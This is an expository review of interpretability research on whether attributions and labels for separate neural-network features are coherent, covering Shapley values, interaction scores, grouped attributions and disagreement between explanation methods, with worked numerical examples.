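# Whether explanations of a neural network's separate features fit together

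## What it means for explanations of separate features to fit together

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they produce the outputs they do. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what these networks can do and what researchers understand about how they do it. Most attempts to close the gap work piece by piece. Some methods score each word of an input by how much it mattered to the output. Others write a short description for each of thousands of units inside the network. Each score or description can look right by itself, even when together they contradict each other or leave out most of what the network does.

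Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, give an example in which GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, produced reasons why a hotel review was truthful and reasons why the same review was deceptive. Either explanation would seem plausible on its own, but both rest on the same evidence, that the review uses a lot of positive language. Positive language can't be a sign of both truth and deception without some further reason, which neither explanation gives.

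To measure this, Zhao and Daumé check whether a model's explanation moves the model towards its own answer. They take the odds the model gives to its answer $a$ over the opposite answer $\neg a$, once with only the question and review $q$ in the prompt and once with the explanation $e$ added. The score is the change in log odds:

$$C(e) = \log\frac{P(a \mid q, e)}{P(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(\neg a \mid q)}$$

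A positive score means the explanation supports the answer. The experiment used three open models that had first been fine-tuned to spot fake hotel and product reviews. Explanations scored below zero 86% of the time for Mistral, 75% for Llama-2 and 62% for Yi-1.5.

Those shares probably overstate the problem a little, because the fine-tuned models were already good at the task and may have started out close to certain. Any added text that makes such a model less certain gets a negative score, even if it doesn't argue for the other side.

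Zhao and Daumé then trained the models to prefer their own high-scoring explanations. Average scores rose for all three, though Mistral's stayed below zero. To test whether the new explanations were also truer to the models, they trained "student" models on 10 or 20 of the original model's answers and explanations, then measured how well the students predicted its answers on new reviews. Students trained on the new explanations did 1.5 to 9.7 points better than those trained on the old ones. This evidence is indirect because the original models' answers were mostly correct, so an explanation that simply taught the task well would also have helped a student.

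### Features, attributions and labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An input feature is one part of what the network receives, such as a word, a patch of pixels or a column in a table. An internal feature is a unit or direction inside the network whose activity researchers take to stand for something. (Confusingly, "activation" is also the word for how strongly one internal feature responds.)

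An attribution is a number for how much one feature contributed to an output. For a text of $n$ tokens, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the attributions as a list $a_1, \dots, a_n$, one score per token. The simplest way to get a score is to delete or mask the token and measure how much the output changes. Other methods use gradients, fit a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, or compute Shapley values, which average a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens. Sun points out that a score for a single token cannot express how tokens relate to each other. For example, when a model checks a claim about someone called Rodney against a piece of evidence, the important fact is that "Rodney" appears in both. An interaction is an effect of two or more features together that is not the sum of their separate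 effects.

Internal features usually get labels instead of scores. A label is a short description of which inputs make the feature respond, and it can be too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine showing pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo to a neuron that responds to pets. The label "animal" is too broad because it fits all six pictures, while the neuron responds only to the dogs and the cat. "Dog" is too narrow because it leaves out the cat.

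Much recent work labels the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into feature strengths $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features, typically under 1% of them for any one input. Dictionaries usually have 16,384 to 262,144 features, far too many to label by hand, so another language model labels each feature from text that activates it. A feature that responds to "freind", "adress"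 and "recieve" would get a label about typos.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it is true of what the network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that an explanation can easily be one without the other. If you train a system to imitate explanations that people wrote, its explanations will sound right but need not reflect the reasons behind its predictions. They also argue that people can't determine whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation, so asking people measures only plausibility. The worst case they describe is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

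### Four tests of coherence

"Coherence" means different things to different authors. Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, list twelve properties of good explanations, and by "coherence" they mean agreement with what the user already believes, or plausibility. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of time-series classifiers, uses the same list but assesses coherence by whether different explanation methods agree. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, define coherence in terms of the reader's understanding. For them, an explanation succeeds if the system's further behaviour doesn't contradict what the reader understood from it, and they say explicitly that the explanation doesn't have to be correct.

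The hotel review calls for a sense that concerns the explanations themselves. A set of explanations is coherent when its members don't contradict one another and together account for the behaviour in question. In practice researchers check this with four different tests:

- Non-contradiction: no two explanations make incompatible claims. Positive language can't be the mark of both a genuine review and a fake one.
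- Additivity: the scores add up for every subset of the features as well as for the whole input. If "very" scores 1 and "good" scores 2, the model should give 1 to "very" alone, 2 to "good" alone and 3 to "very good".
- Sufficiency: the explanations are enough to reproduce the behaviour. The word "great" is not enough to explain a positive verdict if the same model gives "not great" a negative one.
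- Agreement: explanations from different methods, or for different positions in a text, match. Two methods that pick different words as the most important for one prediction fail.

Additivity is much stricter than it looks. Write $f(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The scores pass if

$$f(S) - f(\emptyset) = \sum_{i \in S} a_i \quad \text{for every subset } S.$$

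Many methods guarantee this only when $S$ is the whole input, but a sentence of twenty words has over a million subsets. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) measures the error in the scores when a subset is removed or added back, and sums that error over all subsets. The result also depends on how words are removed. Deleting a word, masking it and replacing it can each give a different $f(S)$, and all three may produce text unlike anything in the model's training data.

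*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) strictly defines part of an input as a sufficient explanation if every input that contains it gets the same prediction. Some tasks make this impossible for any method. If "great" is an input labelled positive and "not great" is one labelled negative, then even the whole input "great" doesn't sufficiently explain its own label, because "not great" contains it. Weinbauer and colleagues searched ten datasets of molecules, proteins and text for such cases and found them in nine. They made up 21% of the entries in a standard set of film-review phrases, partly because that set includes fragments of its own longer sentences. An explanation may therefore fail this test because of the task rather than the explanation method. A common, weaker test deletes everything outside the explanation and checks whether the prediction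 stays the same.

For internal features, a sufficiency test checks whether you could work out what the features do from their labels. One of the three researchers who tried DECODE, a tool for checking labels, found a pair of features that fail this test. One feature responded to words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other only to "state". Each label was faithful to its own feature's examples, but comparing the two features shows that the first covers words beginning with "sta" except "state". Nobody would guess that exception from a label about the prefix. Such pairs seem to be rare. Using a classifier to extend their judgements to all 16,384 features, the three researchers put between 18 and 57 in this category. Natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into text and then rebuild the activation from the text, have a version of the sufficiency test built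 into their training.

Agreement is the easiest test to run, but perhaps the hardest to interpret. Kim and colleagues use agreement among three language models that write labels as a proxy for reliability, and warn that the models may share biases. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because two methods can disagree when each correctly measures something different.

### Passing one test and failing another

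Suppose a model scores "great" at +1, "not great" at −1, and both "not" alone and an empty text at 0. An attribution method assigns −1 to "not" and 0 to "great".

| Words present | Model's output | Sum of the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "great" | +1 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | −1 |
| "not great" | −1 | −1 |

These two attributions don't contradict each other, and they add up to the model's output for the whole phrase, but each is wrong for its word alone. No pair of numbers can be right for both the single words and the phrase. To match the model on single words, "great" must get +1 and "not" must get 0, which sum to +1, but the model gives the phrase −1. The difference of −2 is the effect of the two words appearing together.

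Agreement also fails. A method that deletes one word at a time from the full phrase would give −1 to "great" and −2 to "not", although the arithmetic is correct in both methods.

Weinbauer and colleagues give an example in which every review contains both a comma and a full stop. The explainer highlights the comma when the verdict is positive and the full stop when it is negative. It is perfectly consistent in their sense, because it never gives the same explanation for different verdicts. But it fails sufficiency completely, because both marks appear in every review, whatever the verdict.

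A set of explanations can also do well on these tests and still be false. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every sub-network. Many sub-networks computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and each allowed several readings of its neurons as logic gates, all consistent with the neurons' activity. Several readings are possible because XOR can be built in more than one way. For example, "A or B, but not both" gives the same outputs as "A without B, or B without A". Each reading is internally consistent and reproduces everything the network does. If the network runs only one of these algorithms, the other readings are false, but checking for non-contradiction and sufficiency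 would not reveal which ones.

Explanations can conflict in pre-trained language models as well as in toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied pre-trained models from three families and found that two common ways of identifying which neurons matter disagreed completely about the same neurons. One method sets neurons to zero, and the other replaces their activity with values from other inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two groups that independently analysed the same algorithmic task. Each published what looked like a valid explanation of the same model, but the mechanisms they proposed were incompatible.

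## Features that act only in combination: additive scores and learned groups

Separate scores for "not" and "great" could not describe the phrase "not great", because part of the model's output came from the two words together. Attribution methods still give each word a number, so they need a rule for dividing joint effects among the features involved. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, applies it to a model's input features.

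### How Shapley values divide a joint effect

As before, $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are present. To find the Shapley values, start with no features and add them one at a time in a random order. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ features, this is

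$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. In any order, the credits add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output for an empty one, so the averages do too:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = f(N) - f(\emptyset)$$

This property is called completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists it with three other conditions: interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets all four.

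But completeness only constrains the total for the whole input, and two very different models can get the same scores. Imagine two spam filters that output 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. The AND filter flags a message if it contains both "free" and "prize", while the OR filter flags it if it contains either word.

| Words present | AND filter | OR filter |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "free" | 0 | 1 |
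| "prize" | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the AND filter, the first word to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 1. In the OR filter, the first word adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each word scores 1/2 in either filter. But if you delete "prize" from a message that contains both words, the AND filter's output falls by 1 and the OR filter's doesn't change. The score of 1/2 mispredicts the effect in both filters, and you can't use it to tell them apart.

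To see where the information goes, split the output into a separate contribution $m(T)$ for each subset $T$, which counts only when all the features in $T$ are present:

$$f(S) - f(\emptyset) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} m(T)$$

The AND filter has a single contribution, 1 for the pair. The OR filter has a contribution of 1 for each word and −1 for the pair, because the two words together give 1 and not 2. The Shapley value shares each contribution equally among its members, a formula that *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) gives in a more general setting:

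$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

This gives 1/2 for AND and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for OR. Individual Shapley values therefore can't show whether a model relies on separate effects or on complex interactions, as *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) points out.

Equal sharing also makes the scores depend on how you divide the input. Suppose a third filter flags a message only if it contains "free", "prize" and "click". Each word gets 1/3. If you treat "free prize" as one feature, without changing the filter, there are two necessary features and each gets 1/2. The phrase's score is lower than 2/3, the sum of its two words' scores, and the score for "click" rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Scores for tokens, words and sentences can differ in this way even when each set is correct.

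Other complete methods have similar trouble with AND. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one. Sarpong and Commey apply it to $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, which is AND when both inputs are 0 or 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores at (1, 1) are again 1/2 and 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), they are 0 and 1, because only the second feature changes along that line. Both pairs of scores are complete relative to their own baselines. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so switching between them is unlikely to recover the missing information. However, methods explaining the same prediction can also disagree sharply.

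### Scoring groups of features

If single scores can't represent a joint effect, an obvious alternative is to score groups. To compare the two approaches, Weiqiu You and colleagues, in *Sum-of-Parts*, define an insertion error. Let $G_1, \dots, G_m$ be groups of features with scores $a_1, \dots, a_m$. A group's score counts only when all its members are present, and absent features are set to zero. For a subset $S$, the error is

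$$\text{InsErr}(S) = \Bigl|\, f(S) - f(\emptyset) - \sum_{G_j \subseteq S} a_j \Bigr|$$

and the total insertion error is the sum over all subsets. Ordinary attributions are the special case in which every group has one member.

Give the words in the AND filter any scores $a$ and $b$. The error is $|a|$ when only "free" is present, $|b|$ when only "prize" is present, and $|1 - a - b|$ when both are. The total can't be less than 1, because

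$$|a| + |b| + |1 - a - b| \;\geq\; |a + b + (1 - a - b)| = 1$$

The Shapley scores reach this minimum, but so do the score pairs 1 and 0, and 0 and 0. A single score of 1 for the group of both words has no error on any subset.

The OR filter is less convenient because it needs three scores: 1 for "free," 1 for "prize," and −1 for the pair, which brings the total back to 1 when both words appear. These scores are exact, but a reader could easily take the −1 to mean that "free" and "prize" together are evidence against spam, when it only corrects for double counting. An OR of ten words needs a score for every nonempty subset, which makes 1,023 scores with alternating signs, although "any of these ten words" fully describes the filter.

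*Sum-of-Parts* formalizes the limit on single scores in two theorems. The first concerns insertion error for the sum of two ANDs that share some of their binary features. The features are split into three sets of equal size, $A$, $B$ and $C$. One AND outputs 1 only when every feature in $A$ and $B$ is present, and the other only when every feature in $B$ and $C$ is present, so the sum is 0, 1 or 2. The theorem uses linear programming to give a lower bound on the total insertion error of any per-feature scores. The second theorem gives the same kind of bound on deletion error for an AND of all the features. Deletion error compares the drop in output when features are removed with the scores of the groups that lose a member.

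You et al. conjecture that these errors grow exponentially with the number of features, but they don't prove it. They used a solver to compute the bounds for up to 20 features and fitted exponential curves to the results.

The total error grows mainly because each new feature doubles the number of subsets, so a growing total doesn't mean that the typical error is growing. Deleting one or more of an AND's features lowers its output by exactly 1, so exact scores would have to add up to 1 for every nonempty subset. With 20 features, scores of 1/10 each are the best possible, and their total deletion error is 184,755. Averaged over more than a million subsets, that is about 0.18, compared with 0.25 for two features. For the sum of two ANDs with 18 features, giving every feature a score of zero produces a total insertion error of only 128 over 262,144 subsets. The theorems do establish that per-feature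 scores can't be exact even for very simple functions.

If a function is a polynomial whose terms involve $m$ different sets of features, then $m$ group scores are enough for zero insertion error and zero deletion error. Any function of features that are either present or absent can be written as a polynomial, so this theorem always applies in that setting. But $m$ may be enormous, as it is for OR. Groups are therefore most useful when a model relies on a small number of combinations, and the groups still have to be found.

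### A network that learns its own groups

The Sum-of-Parts method tries to find useful groups by training. It takes an existing network, called the backbone, and builds a new model around it whose output is a weighted sum over groups:

1. A group generator, which is a small attention module, scores the image patches or tokens several times over. Each time, the top 20% become one group. There are at most 20 groups, and they can overlap.
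2. The backbone makes a separate prediction from each group, with everything outside the group blanked out. Its weights stay frozen.
3. A group selector, another attention module, gives each group a weight. It uses a function that sets many weights to exactly zero, so that a reader has fewer groups to look at.
4. The model multiplies each group's prediction by its weight and adds up the results.

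Training uses only the correct answers for the task, with no labels showing which features belong together. The top-20% cutoff would normally block the training signal from reaching the group generator, so You and colleagues scale each group's contribution during training by how much more attention its chosen features received than the rest.

They tested the method on classifying photographs from ImageNet-S, predicting two properties of the universe from CosmoGrid's simulated maps of its matter, and answering reading comprehension questions from MultiRC.

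| Task and measure | Unmodified network | Sum-of-Parts |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S, error rate | 9.7% | 26.7% |
| CosmoGrid, mean squared error | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| MultiRC, error rate | 31.8% | 36.6% |

*Sum-of-Parts* reports the lowest error among the explainable models tested on both image tasks, and a tie for the lowest on MultiRC. But its errors on the image tasks were nearly three times those of the original network. The comparison with other methods also somewhat favours Sum-of-Parts, because the paper turned ordinary attribution methods such as SHAP into competing models by keeping the top 20% of features as a single group, whereas its own model could use 20 groups. The number of groups affected accuracy on ImageNet-S, where the error rate was 6 percentage points higher with two groups than with five, though going beyond five made little difference.

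There was some evidence that the groups are meaningful. On ImageNet-S, they overlapped with human outlines of the objects more than any competitor's did, scoring 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.51 for the next best. You et al. also tested whether the shape of a group could give away the answer before the backbone had seen any of the image. They trained a second network to guess a photograph's class from the group outlines alone, and it was right 0.10% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 13.4% for outlines from one competing method.

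The weighted sum matches the new model's output exactly, but this doesn't make it an explanation of the original network, which made different and more accurate predictions. If a group contains a dog's ear and nose, the sum also doesn't show whether the backbone needs both or only one of them, which is the same ambiguity as between AND and OR. A group's contribution doesn't predict the effect of removing that group from the picture either, because the generator and selector would then produce new groups and weights.

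### What complete scores can't tell you about behaviour

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if its input changed. A bank customer might want to know whether a higher income would improve their chance of a loan, and a hospital might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at such questions.

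Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature's score must be the score it would get from its own function alone. Completeness means the same as before, except that the total is measured from the model's average output over a chosen set of baseline inputs.

The theorem treats the user's problem as a test between two hypotheses, for example that raising a feature slightly raises the output, or that it lowers it. The user sees only the attributions. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst possible model. For any rule the user might follow,

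$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always accepting the first hypothesis gives 1 and 0. No way of reading the scores guarantees a better trade-off than these.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline must lie outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size easily meet the second condition. If the user already knows the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply and the attributions are reliable.

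A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a loan model uses only income $t$, the applicant has $t = 1$, and the baseline is $t = 0$. One model is $f(t) = t$. Another is

$$f(t) = \begin{cases} 3t & \text{if } t \leq \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 2 - t & \text{if } t > \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so any complete method gives income a score of 1 in both. But a slightly higher income raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this example in their proof. They fix any behaviour near the input, then change the model farther from the input until the attribution equals any number they choose. Linearity lets them do this separately for each feature.

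The theorem is about how little you can infer from attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP's do. Other papers sometimes describe it loosely. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions, but SHAP satisfies both of these. *Sum-of-Parts* presents it as a result about highly non-linear models, but the second loan model has only two straight pieces.

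The theorem concerns only the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is common. They show that for simple models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the model's slope at least a quarter of the time, under a mild condition on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, and checked the attributions against what the networks did when a feature changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but were also close to chance on images.

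These experiments don't cover text, and a word that is only present or absent doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. But the two spam filters show the same problem on a small scale, because their scores are identical even though deleting a word affects each filter differently.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether deleting "prize" changes the verdict, you can delete it and run the filter again. Broader questions take more runs. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether small changes to ten pixels can shift a model's output by more than 1%. If the output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together, so direct querying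 isn't a general substitute for attributions.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down the functions the model might be computing, given what the user already knows. SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree, and gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that it is differentiable. Both can become informative under stronger assumptions. A list of scores that is useful for a model known to be simple may therefore be nearly useless when the model could be computing any function.

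*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), despite its similar name, is a separate result. It shows that when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rely on different features. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable but no longer ranks features within a collinear group. The AND and OR filters pose a problem even with one model and unrelated words.

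### Additive scores as summaries

Shapley values are still correct as averages. Sarpong and Commey describe another way to compute them, KernelSHAP, which fits an additive model to the outputs for all subsets. The fit must be exact for the full and empty inputs, and it gives the most weight to subsets that are nearly full or nearly empty. The Shapley values are the coefficients of the best fit, so they are a compromise between many different effects. If the model has no interactions, the scores are right for every subset.

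*Shapley in Context* (2026) defends the scores for language models in finance, where a model might read a document to judge a customer's risk. It argues that Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy conditions that people in the field would expect, mostly about monotonicity, and are therefore reliable for comparing features within one model or the same feature across models. One condition, which Sarpong and Commey call consistency, says that if a feature adds at least as much in one model as in another for every subset of the other features, its score in the first model must be at least as high. This guarantee is sensible, but it doesn't work in reverse, and a higher score doesn't mean that removing the feature would have a larger effect on a particular message.

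*Generalized Functional ANOVA* also provides some empirical support. It compared SHAP scores with estimates of each feature's separate effect across several datasets and model types, and found strong overall agreement, including in how the two ranked features by importance. The ranking covers a whole dataset, where joint effects in individual cases may average out. Such a ranking may be all someone needs to choose which columns of a table to keep collecting, but the agreement is much weaker support for using SHAP scores to explain a single decision.

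Language models usually sample their words from a probability distribution, so the same input can give different outputs. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the usual guarantees assume a deterministic model, and show that whether these guarantees still hold depends on how the method is implemented. Using a probability as the output, instead of a sampled answer, avoids this source of noise.

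### Reporting the interactions

A single extra number, the interaction between the two words, is enough to distinguish the two spam filters:

$$f(\{1,2\}) - f(\{1\}) - f(\{2\}) + f(\emptyset)$$

The interaction is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. When there are other features, the interaction may depend on which of them are present, so a method has to average over subsets of them. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) covers two common ways to do this. The Banzhaf index gives every subset the same weight, while the Shapley index weights subsets according to their size. The two can give different numbers for the same pair, so an interaction score is hard to interpret unless the report names the index.

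The main obstacle is the number of combinations. A text of 1,000 words has about half a million pairs of words and 166 million triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few combinations matter, which lets it find them without checking every one. It runs the model on masked inputs, chosen using a technique from error-correcting codes so that each important combination produces a recognisable pattern in the outputs. An algorithm then uses these patterns to identify the combinations.

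Kang and colleagues give the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Per-feature methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which is odd because neither word is positive by itself. SPEX reports the pair as an interaction. To test whether such explanations are faithful, they used them to predict the model's output for 10,000 random maskings of each text. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than per-feature methods. On a question-answering dataset, its interactions also matched the sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer, which is evidence that the interactions are plausible but not that they are faithful.

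SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this by a factor of about ten. They run the model on random maskings, train a set of decision trees to imitate its outputs, and read the interactions off the trees. Across four datasets, the result predicted the model's outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than the best per-feature scores, which stopped improving as the number of runs increased. (They also applied the method to attention heads, which are parts of the model and not of its input.)

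Butler and colleagues used the LASSO, a form of linear regression, for the per-feature scores because SHAP's predictions were worse than always guessing the model's average output. This is partly because a random masking removes about half the words, while SHAP gives the most weight to inputs with nearly all or nearly none of them. Still, SHAP scores are likely to mislead anyone who uses them to predict what the model would do with half the text.

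ProxySPEX works well with decision trees because important interactions tend to be nested. When a combination of words mattered, over 80% of the smaller combinations left by dropping one word also mattered. Interactions can be nested like this even when the individual words have no effect of their own. ProxySPEX measures importance with Fourier coefficients, and an AND of three words, which has an effect only when all three are present, has equally large coefficients for every subset of them.

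The explanations also get long. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 coefficients to match the accuracy of the full set for film reviews and image captions. That is a tiny fraction of the number of word subsets in a text of several hundred words, but few people would read 200 interactions to understand one output.

Thies and colleagues make the interaction scores more accurate. Their method, ProxySHAP, also trains decision trees to imitate the model, but it computes the trees' interactions exactly and can then correct for the difference between the trees and the model. Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, it had lower errors than the previous best methods, with both few and many model runs. The correction becomes unreliable for larger combinations and can make the scores worse, so they recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. With 30 or more features,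 the number of runs should be much larger than $n^{k-1}$ for combinations of up to $k$ features out of $n$. Triples in a text of 100 words would therefore need far more than 10,000 runs.

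## Several methods explaining one prediction

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who explained models as part of their work at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed, which the researchers called the disagreement problem.

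### How much methods disagree

Nearly all the interviewees thought that raw scores from different methods weren't comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

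Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both position and sign match. The remaining two measures compare how two methods order a chosen set of features. Spearman's rank correlation runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The other measure is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

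These measures can give very different scores. If one method's top four words are, in order, A, B, C, D and another's are E, A, B, C, feature agreement is 3/4 but rank agreement is zero.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on models trained on data about criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset, with seven features), data about loan applicants, news sentences and photographs. LIME fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near one input, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The other four methods, including Integrated Gradients, use gradients. The plain gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, SmoothGrad averages that slope over noisy copies of the input, and Gradient×Input multiplies the slope by the feature's value.

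For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but any two lists of the top five out of seven features must share at least three. On news sentences, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Sarpong and Commey cite a median rank correlation below 0.5 from this study, but its main text gives no overall median.

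In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and Gradient×Input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness.

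In the study, 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements, but this figure comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. In the journal version, which has the same title, Krishna et al. (2024) say more modestly that practitioners often use ad hoc heuristics.

Measuring faithfulness may not resolve disagreements between methods either. According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found that popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and that the method ranked best on one metric was often the worst on another. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* examines the same problem for classifiers of tabular data.

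### Different answers or different questions

Two attributions contradict each other only if they answer the same question. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that determine what a score means, though most methods involve only some of them:

- The value function: what the model's output is taken to be when a feature is absent.
- The reference: the input, or set of inputs, that the method compares the real one with.
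- The path: the route from the reference to the real input, for methods that add up slopes along the way.
- The perturbations: which altered inputs the method tries, for methods such as LIME.
- The conservation rule: what quantity the method passes backwards through the network's layers, for methods that trace the output back to the input.

For example, the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ has a slope of about 0.03 at $x = 1$, so the plain gradient gives the feature almost no importance there. Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 gives it 0.99. Both are correct, because the output rises a great deal between 0 and 1 but has almost stopped rising by 1.

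Even scores with opposite signs can be compatible. One of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees had seen one method treat a bankruptcy as counting towards a loan denial and another treat it as counting against it, and called this "a clear disagreement". But in the second loan model in the previous section, income has a score of +1 relative to the baseline, although a slightly higher income would lower the output.

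This helps explain a pattern in Krishna and colleagues' results on COMPAS. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes. Gradient×Input also multiplies the slope by the feature's value, and Integrated Gradients multiplies it by the feature's distance from the reference.

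Two methods that both compute exact Shapley values can still disagree when features are correlated. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, simplified here. A model outputs $f = x_1 + 2x_2$. In the data, $x_1$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $x_2$ follows a bell curve centred on $x_1$ with a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 0. The input to explain is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$, for which the model outputs 3.

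Marginal SHAP fills in a missing feature with values from the whole dataset. Conditional SHAP uses only the values you would expect given the features still present. For instance, if only $x_1 = 1$ is present, the values it fills in for $x_2$ average 1, which already gives an output of 3.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| Output with $x_1$ only | 1 | 3 |
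| Output with $x_2$ only | 2 | 2.76 |
| Output with both | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 1 | 1.62 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 2 | 1.38 |

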